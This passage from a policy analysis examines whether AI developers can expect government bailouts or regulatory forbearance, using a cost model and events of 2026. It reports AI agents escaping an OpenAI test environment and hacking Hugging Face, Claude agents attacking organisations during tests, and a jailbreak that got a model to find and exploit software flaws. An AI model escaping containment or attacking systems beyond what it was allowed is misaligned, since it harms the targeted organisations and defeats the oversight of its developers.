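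But two months later, the White House urged federal agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents. It presented this as an update to ageing rules, but Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer argue that it would protect developers from paying damages after attacks like the one on Hugging Face. If they are right, developers have some reason to expect protection after smaller accidents despite Bessent's refusal. Private insurance may also be harder to get. Trout (2026) reports in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that some insurers have started to exclude AI risks, though others are entering the market to cover them. If no insurer covers a risk, more victims may turn to the state.

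In his November 2025 post, Altman wrote of commercial failure that "if we screw up and can't fix it, we should fail". But according to CIOL's *Let the market decide* (2025), he accepted that the state might have to act as insurer of last resort in a catastrophe, such as an AI-driven cyberattack on a whole country. The reverse would be better for safety. Expecting help after a commercial failure can make a developer more careful, because its owners have more to lose from an accident, while expecting help after an accident makes it less careful. Altman may have meant only that the government would deal with the emergency and look after victims. That would weaken OpenAI's incentives to be careful only to the extent that OpenAI would otherwise have paid for this help.

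By the same reasoning, Schiff's campaign could make an accident more likely. In the base model, the promise of a commercial rescue reduced the chance of an accident by raising the owners' stake from $800 billion to $1,000 billion. That benefit would disappear if the campaign convinced everyone that no such rescue would come.

Borrowing could reverse this. If lenders expected a rescue and their cheap loans replaced a fifth of the owners' $1,000 billion stake, the owners would again have only $800 billion to lose, and the safety benefit would disappear. With more borrowing than that, expecting a rescue would make accidents more likely, so a believable refusal to rescue the company would improve safety. It is hard to say which effect is larger in practice. Past rescues have often protected lenders better than shareholders, which makes the harmful effect more likely. But OpenAI's partners owe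 much of the debt behind its data centres, so that debt speeds up construction without directly reducing what OpenAI's owners have at stake.

A rescue is also less likely after an accident than after a crash. An accident may ruin only the developer that caused it, and Sacks's argument that others would take its place is strongest in that case. An accident that frightens customers and investors away from the whole industry is more dangerous, because the government might then support the entire market and find it hard to exclude the company responsible.

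A developer in December 2026 could reasonably expect some help for lenders and financial markets in an industry-wide crash. The developer's shareholders had little reason to expect a rescue if it failed alone, and even less if it failed because of its own accident.

### Has it changed any safety decision?

There is no direct evidence that expecting a bailout has changed a developer's safety decisions. None of the letters, interviews and articles about a possible AI bailout describes a developer cutting a test short or releasing a model early because it expected a rescue.

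Evidence that expected bailouts make AI developers take more risks would be hard to find even if the effect were real. Dam and Koetter could measure the effect in German banks because they had data on thousands of banks and many actual rescues. There are few frontier AI developers, and the US government has not yet rescued one. Researchers could check whether developers spent more on safety after the refusals of November 2025, but they would need detailed figures from inside the companies. They would also struggle to separate the refusals' effect from that of competition, which gives developers a reason to hurry whether or not they expect help. Internal emails disclosed in a lawsuit might be more informative.

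Lenders' expectations of a bailout would be easier to study than developers'. If the price of debt issued by a developer or its partners fell when officials ruled out a rescue, the drop would suggest that lenders had been counting on one, but it would not show that the developer had taken less care with its models.

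## Whether AI developers have reason to expect forbearance

A promise not to rescue AI developers is hard to test until one of them fails. It is easier to judge whether governments will restrain a developer, because by December 2026 they had had several chances to do so. In June 2026, for example, a US government order led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models for everyone.

### The June 2026 export-control order

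Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, which Anthropic considered better than nearly all human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 went on general release with strong safeguards against such use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defending computer systems.

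On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to immediately suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter cited national security but gave no details of the concern. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from all users.

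The law firm Greenberg Traurig described this as the first known use of export controls of this kind. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (Egan, 2026), by a former legal adviser to the State Department, also treats it as unprecedented.

The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. A senior official also objected that Anthropic had handled the problem recklessly and damaged the government's trust, according to Lawrence's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026).

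Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and exposed nothing special. It gave the same tasks to other models, and several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could write the demonstration code. Anthropic argued that if a government applied this standard to every developer, it would stop almost all new releases.

On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and four days later it lifted the controls completely. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with an extra filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised to give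 the government earlier access to future models, as well as computing power to test them. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce".

The order is strong evidence that the US government is willing to restrain a leading developer. The government acted three days after the release, even though no harm had been reported and the company helps the United States stay ahead of China in AI.

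It is much less clear that a safer developer would have avoided the order. Anthropic says that the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre considered both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If so, it is hard to see what the company should have done differently before the release. But most of the details come from Anthropic, which had an interest in making the order look unjustified, and the government may have had evidence that it didn't share. There was also a sensible reason to be stricter with Fable 5 than with GPT-5.5. A variation on a jailbreak might unlock something worse in a more capable model.

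Export controls were also poorly suited to the purpose. They limit foreigners' access to a technology, and American customers lost Fable 5 only because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign. A developer that feared a similar order could start checking its users' nationality, which would let it keep serving Americans without making its model any safer.

The halt probably cost Anthropic much less than the $40 billion that a halt costs in the model of forbearance. If Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had been earning $20 billion a year, 18 days without them would have cost about $1 billion in sales, and customers could still use Anthropic's older models. But nobody at the company knew on 12 June how long the halt would last, and the next developer to receive such a letter won't know either.

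### Early access to new models

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order said that it did not create a licensing requirement, but Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the result a "de facto" licensing system, partly because OpenAI had limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request.

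A company can legally refuse a request, but after June developers had good reason to worry about the consequences of refusing. Early access should also make the threat of restraint more effective, because officials are more likely to find a problem if they test every major model before release than if they wait for someone else to report one.

But in mid-October the government still hadn't published the framework. Conner noted that outsiders didn't know which models it covered or who had seen it. In November The Information reported that the administration was still withholding it (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

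Some secrecy about the government's tests is useful, because a developer that knew the exact questions could train its model to pass them without making it safer. The government has less reason to hide which dangers it tests for and what happens to a model that fails. Developers need to know both to decide where to spend their safety budgets. Without published criteria, outsiders also can't tell whether officials have let a dangerous model through or sincerely judged it safe.

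### After the Hugging Face break-in

AI agents that had escaped from an OpenAI test hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. According to KQED, OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to leave the test environment or attack another company. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it found out only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

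California filed that complaint on 16 November. It accuses OpenAI of using a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous, and of missing or ignoring earlier signs that agents had escaped. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack one of "80 known incidents", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to single it out for a problem every major AI lab had identified.

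Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. A court order to change how OpenAI tests models would directly restrain its conduct, and could matter far more to the company than a fine. But getting one could take years, since the allegations are still unproven and the state took four months to file them.

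OpenAI may have caused part of the delay. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) describes the state's claim that the company obstructed its investigation by answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. If the claim is true, a developer can make regulators less likely to restrain it by withholding evidence, and a regulator that fully intends to act may look lenient to outsiders.

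Outside California, Pennsylvania's attorney general, a Republican, joined a coalition of states demanding answers from OpenAI, according to his office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Private groups can also go to court. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four organisations ask a California court for an order against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX over a series of incidents in which AI agents acted without human control. Lenient officials can't stop a suit like this, so their leniency is worth less to a developer.

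OpenAI itself reported the break-in to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees advanced models, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. In October, the Commission sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose Claude model had attacked three organisations during tests. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported on 6 December that formal investigations could open that month or in January. Officially, the Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

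US federal authorities seem to have done much less. Boone, Johnson and The Straits Times mention no federal order, fine or prosecution over the break-in in their accounts of California's suit. Congress did hear evidence on the wider problem. Johnson reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, testified that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they are testing.

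Whether this was forbearance depends on what powers federal agencies had. Prosecutors would have struggled, because federal hacking law mostly covers intentional break-ins and nobody has shown that anyone at OpenAI intended this one. But the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that mislead consumers, and misleading consumers is one of California's allegations. The Commerce Department could perhaps have barred OpenAI's foreign employees from working with the experimental models, as it had barred Anthropic's from working with Fable 5. The federal government could probably have done something, though no agency had a power that clearly fitted the case.

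### Penalties under the new AI laws

As of early December 2026, no frontier developer is publicly known to have been penalized under California's frontier AI law, SB 53, or the EU AI Act.

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for preventing catastrophes. The next month, the Midas Project, a campaign group, alleged that OpenAI had violated the law with a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI had rated the model a "high" cybersecurity risk. The group said that OpenAI's plan therefore required extra safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety work, and that OpenAI had released it without them.

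OpenAI answered that the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that its tests suggested this model couldn't. It admitted that its plan's wording was "ambiguous". The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating. The office might have been lenient, still investigating, or sincerely convinced that OpenAI was right.

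The dispute exposed a weakness in the law. A developer writes the plan it must follow, so it can reduce its legal risk by promising less or writing vaguely. Even if a regulator punished every broken promise, developers would still have a reason to make fewer promises.

The penalties under SB 53 are also small. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* limits them to $1 million per violation and allows only the attorney general to sue. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators cut the maximum from $10 million before the bill passed. They also narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm. These limits may help explain why the title page of California's complaint against OpenAI cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws instead of SB 53.

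The EU can impose much larger fines, up to 3 percent of a company's yearly sales, or $1.5 billion for a developer with sales of $50 billion. In the model, expecting such a fine lowers the chance of an accident only from 0.125 to 0.119 percent, while expecting a halt costing $40 billion lowers it to 0.056 percent. Expecting a $1 million fine makes no visible difference. The Commission can also restrict an AI model's access to the European market, which would worry a developer far more than the fine.

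It is too early to call the lack of European penalties forbearance. The Commission gained its enforcement powers only on 2 August, after the break-in. The AI Act also exempts research, and Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers what happened. One possible answer, in Stanciuc's account, is that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research. It would be forbearance if the Commission decided that the Act covers such tests but dropped the case to avoid a quarrel with Washington.

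### Politics in Washington

President Trump has given developers some reason to expect leniency. In November 2026 he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations*. Earlier that month he had said he didn't mind guardrails, as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed*. A developer could infer that it will escape restraint whenever it can argue that a halt would help China. Every frontier developer in the country can make that argument, although it didn't protect Anthropic in June.

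The administration and its allies have also tried to stop states from regulating AI. In November 2025, 36 state attorneys general opposed a plan to use a defence bill to override state AI laws, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). Congress left the plan out of the bill, but in December Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

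These efforts matter because a developer escapes restraint only if every authority with power over it holds back. Suppose Washington, California and the European Commission each have an 80 percent chance of sparing a developer and decide independently. The chance that all three spare it is only 51 percent. If Washington blocked California from acting, the chance would rise to 64 percent.

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals from members of Congress to give the federal government clearer powers. Each would set up a regulator within the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in place. None had become law by early December.

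| Proposal | What sets it apart |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside AI companies and makes developers liable for harm that their models unintentionally do to others |

A power to block models makes forbearance easy, because a release goes ahead if the regulator does nothing. Under the MONITOR Act, a model would stay off the market until the regulator approved it, so officials who wanted to be lenient would have to approve the release and answer for it later. The SAFE AI Act's liability rule would let victims sue without waiting for a regulator, though this wouldn't help if the developer couldn't pay.

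All three proposals put the regulator in a department that answers to the president. A president who opposes robust regulation could appoint a head of the regulator who rarely used its powers, and Trump could veto a bill even if Democrats controlled Congress. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not start for 18 months.

Developers have asked for binding rules. In June Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent legal process, and that the rules should apply equally to all frontier developers. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the government should also be able to block risky training. In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, including by requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing, according to a blog post by Goryachev.

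Companies that were sure of forbearance would have less reason to ask for regulation. But they risk little by asking, and a rule that binds every developer does little harm to any one developer's competitive position. Large companies may also find it easier to comply than small ones. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) reports that David Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". A simpler possible explanation for Anthropic's requests is that it had just been through a halt with no published rules and didn't want another.

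### What a developer could reasonably expect

These events may mean that forbearance is the norm and June was an exception. The lack of penalties and the federal response to the Hugging Face break-in support this reading, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6. There may also have been no penalties because SB 53 and the Commission's powers were both less than a year old, and few regulators complete a major case that quickly.

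A more hopeful reading is that the threat to restrain developers has become credible. The government halted the most capable models on the market within days, and a developer that had an accident could now expect trouble from state attorneys general and from Europe. But credible restraint should bear some relation to danger. A jailbreak that had harmed nobody led to a halt in June, yet there is no public sign of a federal order after agents hacked a real company in July.

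The record best fits government restraint that is real but hard to predict. Anthropic's model also attacked three organisations, and there is no sign of a federal order over that either, so the government does not seem to have been punishing Anthropic and protecting OpenAI. The difference may have more to do with the type of incident. The government could quickly apply export controls to a publicly released model, but no agency had an equally obvious tool for laboratory accidents. A developer might reasonably conclude that it should worry more about a released model than about its internal tests, even though the tests caused the more serious incident.

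The official's complaint about recklessness may have meant that Anthropic was slow to deal with a danger, in which case punishing it would encourage other developers to respond quickly. But if its real offence was arguing with officials, punishing it would teach other developers to stay on good terms with the government.

The second lesson could be costly. Suppose that a developer can lower its chance of a halt by spending money on political favour, y, as well as on safety, x, and that a dollar spent on favour works five times as well for this purpose. In billions of dollars, the developer minimises

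x + y + 0.02e^(−x)V + 0.5e^(−x−5y)R,

with V = 800 and R = 40 as before. It then spends about 0.3 on favour and cuts its safety spending from 3.6 to 3.0. The chance of an accident nearly doubles, although the developer still fears being halted.

| What the developer expects from the regulator | Chance of an accident |
|---|---|
| A 10% chance of forbearance | 0.059% |
| A 90% chance of forbearance | 0.11% |
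| Halts that political favour can prevent | 0.10% |
| One halt for certain, however safe it is | 0.13% |

Arbitrary halts do slightly more harm than having no regulator, which gives a 0.125 percent chance of an accident. A developer that is sure to lose 40 whatever it does is worth only 760 to its owners, so they have less to lose in an accident. These figures don't account for the dangerous models that even arbitrary halts will sometimes stop.

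Developers may also respond to uncertainty by being careful about everything, particularly if their managers fear a halt more than their shareholders do. That would be a benefit of the June order, but it depends on developers believing that care will help them. Anthropic had doubled the number of staff working on Fable 5's safeguards in the month before the release, and the government halted it anyway. A rival could conclude that it needs either even better safeguards or better political connections.

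## Whether one kind of protection leads to the other

The same government often influences both the chance of a bailout and the chance of forbearance, which the model has so far treated as separate numbers. A decision about one can change what the government wants to do about the other. If it refuses to rescue a developer, for example, it may become more reluctant to impose a halt that could bankrupt the company.

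### The advantage of seeming indispensable

A developer can benefit from seeming too important to fail even if it never needs a rescue. Leicht compares OpenAI with the British East India Company, which was in serious financial trouble in the 1770s. Britain supported the company with subsidies and protective laws because its collapse would have damaged the empire's trade and administration.

Leicht thinks OpenAI wants a similar position more for the favourable policies it brings than for the rescue. Developers need permits and electricity for their data centres, and legal rules that let them use data without constant lawsuits. As AI becomes less popular, politicians have more reason to withdraw their support. But they may worry that doing so would cause the stock market to crash and the developer's business partners to fail, and leave the government to pay the developer's debts.

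Leicht writes about industrial policy and thinks much of this support is good for the country. But a regulator deciding whether to halt a dangerous model could have the same worries about a crash, losses to the developer's partners, and having to pay the developer's debts. Only the last involves a bailout. The crash and the partners' losses would be at least as bad if the state was certain not to pay. A developer could therefore be sure of never getting a bailout and still expect forbearance, because so many other companies depend on it.

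This kind of protection may not last. Leicht notes that President Trump has often been quick to drop partners who became a burden, and Anthropic's importance did not prevent the export-control order of June 2026.

### When a state has promised not to pay

In the earlier example, a model has a 1 percent chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, and a halt costs the developer $40 billion and prevents $100 billion of expected harm. Suppose the developer also has large debts, and the halt has a one-in-four chance of bankrupting it. A disorderly bankruptcy would cost the rest of the economy $500 billion, but the government could reduce this to $50 billion by stepping in.

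If the government is willing to step in, the expected cost of the halt is $52.5 billion (40 + 0.25 × 50), so the halt is worthwhile. If it has promised not to and keeps its promise, the expected cost is $165 billion (40 + 0.25 × 500), and letting the model run is the better choice. The model is equally dangerous in both cases, so the regulator forbears because of the promise.

Something similar happened in the savings and loan crisis, when the deposit insurer left insolvent thrifts open because it couldn't afford to close them. The parallel is imperfect because the insurer had a duty to pay depositors, while a government has no such duty to an AI developer's lenders.

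A promise to pay can also cause forbearance. If the state has guaranteed a developer's debts, it must pay the creditors when a halt bankrupts the developer. If officials cared only about their own budget, they would rather let other people lose $500 billion than spend $50 billion of public money, so refusing to guarantee the debts would make them more willing to order a halt. But voters tend to blame a government for a crash no matter who bears the losses, so officials probably worry more about the economy than about the cost to the state.

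In an interview published on 1 October, Trump said that regulating AI could put companies out of business (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). Asked about reports that OpenAI's agents had breached federal websites, he threatened penalties "that are not going to be acceptable to them", but added that he didn't have to destroy the industry. This suggests that he would be willing to hurt a developer but not to ruin it.

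Most halts wouldn't ruin a developer. Google has income from other businesses, and Anthropic survived 18 days without its newest models. The problem is most likely to arise with a start-up that has borrowed heavily, or with a long halt that affects the whole industry.

### Plans for public shareholdings

A government that owned shares in a developer would lose money by restraining it. The idea of government ownership came from OpenAI's Sam Altman, who suggested it to Trump in early 2025, according to NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants*. In April 2026 OpenAI published a proposal for a "Public Wealth Fund" that would invest in AI developers and in companies that use AI, and share the returns with every citizen.

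Trump publicly took up the idea on 5 June, telling reporters that companies could give "pieces" of themselves to the American public and that people would like AI better as a result (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). Mueller (2026), in *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes*, reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put the shares into Trump Accounts, investment accounts for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a state investment fund.

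On 2 July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had suggested giving the US government 5 percent of the company. The stake would be worth $42.6 billion at OpenAI's most recent valuation, and the plan might need an act of Congress (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government*).

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill on 18 June that would give the public half of each of the largest AI companies, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The bill had little chance of becoming law while Republicans controlled Congress.

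| | OpenAI's reported offer | Sanders's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Public share of each company | 5% | 50% |
| How the public would get it | A gift from the company | A one-time tax paid in shares |
| Estimated value | $42.6 billion | $7 trillion across the industry |
| Voting power | Not known | An independent commission would vote the shares |

Other developers were less keen than OpenAI. Mueller reported that executives at Microsoft and Meta had responded coldly. Anthropic had mentioned state investment funds in a policy paper, but The Next Web's *Anthropic and the Trump administration deny discussing a government stake* cites an unnamed source who said the two had not discussed one. The reported plan could also have covered Google. The Washington Times (2026) reported that xAI's Elon Musk had spoken in April of a "universal high income" paid through federal cheques.

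In the October interview, Trump ruled out nationalising the leading developers. When asked about taking shares in them, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that." There was still no public sign of an agreement by early December.

### Would a shareholder government hold back?

Nat Purser of Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, told NOTUS that the government would be "a shareholder and a regulator at the same time" and might enforce safety rules less strictly to protect its investment. But with a 5 percent stake, a halt that cost a developer $40 billion would cost the government only $2 billion, compared with the $100 billion of expected harm in the earlier example. The government's 21 percent tax on profits already gives it a larger financial interest in any profitable company than a 5 percent stake would.

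But share prices are much more visible than tax receipts. Trump boasted in the October interview that the government had made about $60 billion from its 10 percent stake in the chipmaker Intel. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Mueller he did not expect AI companies to pay normal dividends for a very long time. Until they did, the government could profit only from a rising share price. If a halt reduced OpenAI's value by a fifth, a 5 percent stake would lose about $8.5 billion on paper, perhaps within a day.

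A public fund would spread this interest to voters. Sanders's office estimates that his fund could initially pay everyone in the country more than $1,000 a year. If AI shares then fell by a fifth and the fund kept paying out the same proportion of its value, each person would lose about $200 a year. A regulator who halted a leading developer could cut millions of people's incomes.

A stake could also make a bailout more generous. The government wiped out General Motors' shareholders when it rescued the company, but it would find that harder to do at a failing developer whose shareholders included every American household.

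OpenAI probably isn't offering shares just to buy forbearance. In the model, guaranteed forbearance saves the owners only about $0.8 billion per release, while 5 percent of an $800 billion company is worth $40 billion. The owners would need forbearance on about 50 releases to recover that amount. OpenAI may be more interested in public goodwill, or in heading off larger demands like Sanders's. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, told NOTUS that the talks showed AI companies were afraid of scrutiny and regulation.

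### The case for public ownership

Public ownership can also make AI companies easier to restrain. Under Sanders's bill, a seven-member commission would use the public's votes to block harmful decisions. The president would nominate its members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. Sanders's article *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* also proposed giving the government as many seats on each company's board as the other owners have.

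Directors can ask for test results and internal messages as part of their job, whereas California says its subpoenas to OpenAI produced little. With enough votes, directors could also delay a release without proving that the company had broken a law. That power would have been useful after the Hugging Face break-in, when no federal agency had one that clearly applied. But directors can only learn what the company knows, and OpenAI says it learned of that attack from Hugging Face.

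A fund that owned half of every leading developer would also gain little when one of them overtook another, so it would have less reason than other shareholders to want a race. A government that took the public's interests seriously would care about the harm from an accident as well as the value of its shares.

However, officials may not use their votes this way. Publicly owned utilities in the United States break environmental rules more often than private ones. Deutscher cites the "golden share" that US Steel gave the government to win approval for a merger. It lets officials veto some business decisions without the government owning much of the company, but one of its main uses is to stop the company from closing plants. Officials could similarly use a golden share in an AI developer to keep its data centres running.

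A small stake without special voting rights, such as a gift of 5 percent, seems the worst arrangement for safety. It would give the government a reason to protect the share price but almost no control over the company. A 50 percent stake would give it a stronger reason to protect the price, but also enough control to make the company safer if the commission were independent.

### Can a backlash and a bailout happen together?

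Developers may not be able to count on every kind of protection at once. Trout considers a regulatory backlash and a bailout "mutually exclusive to an extent". Voters angry enough to demand strict rules are unlikely to want their taxes spent on the company responsible. Trout points out that the accidents at Three Mile Island and Fukushima badly damaged the profits of each country's nuclear industry, and that nuclear accidents helped anti-nuclear movements succeed as far away as Germany and Switzerland.

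But Fukushima is also a counterexample, because Japan shut down its reactors while keeping TEPCO in business and helping to pay the victims. Trout's claim holds better for TEPCO's shareholders, who lost most of their money, than for its lenders, who lost nothing.

An AI accident could end in much the same way. Suppose a model causes a disaster. The government bans the model and pays the victims, but it also lends the developer enough to survive because hospitals and the armed forces use its other products. The ban costs the owners $200 billion, but they keep the remaining $600 billion of their company's value.

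If the owners foresaw this and did not fear being halted before an accident, they would accept a 0.5 percent risk, compared with 0.125 percent if they expected to lose all $800 billion. With a strict regulator, they would accept 0.083 and 0.056 percent, respectively. With or without a strict regulator, the developer takes less care when its owners expect to lose less, even though it expects a severe backlash.

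Trout's claim would be stronger if the backlash made the whole industry so unpopular or unprofitable that the government no longer wanted to save any of it. A developer would then have good reason to fear an accident. But it could still expect forbearance before an accident, as TEPCO could until the tsunami.

### How a refusal to pay affects forbearance

A credible refusal to bail out developers would probably not change forbearance toward companies that could survive a halt, because officials would still worry about competition with China and about cutting off customers. It would probably increase forbearance toward a heavily indebted developer whose collapse would hurt many others, because officials could no longer use a bailout to soften the effects of a halt.

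Over a longer period, refusing to bail out developers could reduce forbearance. Lenders who knew that the state wouldn't repay them would lend less and charge more, so developers would have less debt and a halt would threaten fewer other companies. A refusal therefore works best before developers borrow. By December 2026 the industry had already borrowed so much that a refusal was more likely to bring indebted developers extra forbearance at first.

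If refusing bailouts makes developers expect more forbearance, that could cancel the benefits of the refusal. Suppose a developer expects a 50 percent chance of a bailout after an accident and a 30 percent chance of forbearance. In the model, its accident risk is then 0.091 percent. If the developer stops expecting a bailout and nothing else changes, the risk falls to 0.067 percent. The expected chance of forbearance would have to rise to 70 percent to cancel this improvement. But if accidents after which a state could still rescue the owners made up only a quarter of the risk, a rise to 40 percent would be enough.

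Refusing a bailout reduces the risk much more if the bailout would also have covered the cost of a halt. In the version where a state could always rescue the owners, a 50 percent chance of such a bailout would raise the risk to 0.133 percent. If the state refused to pay, the risk would be lower even if the developer became certain of forbearance, at 0.125 percent.

The government could avoid much of this conflict by refusing to protect shareholders while keeping the means to limit the damage to everyone else. In the earlier example, the expected cost of halting the indebted developer would stay at $52.5 billion even if its owners lost everything in bankruptcy, so the regulator would still have reason to act. But if limiting the damage meant repaying lenders, they would have less reason to be careful.
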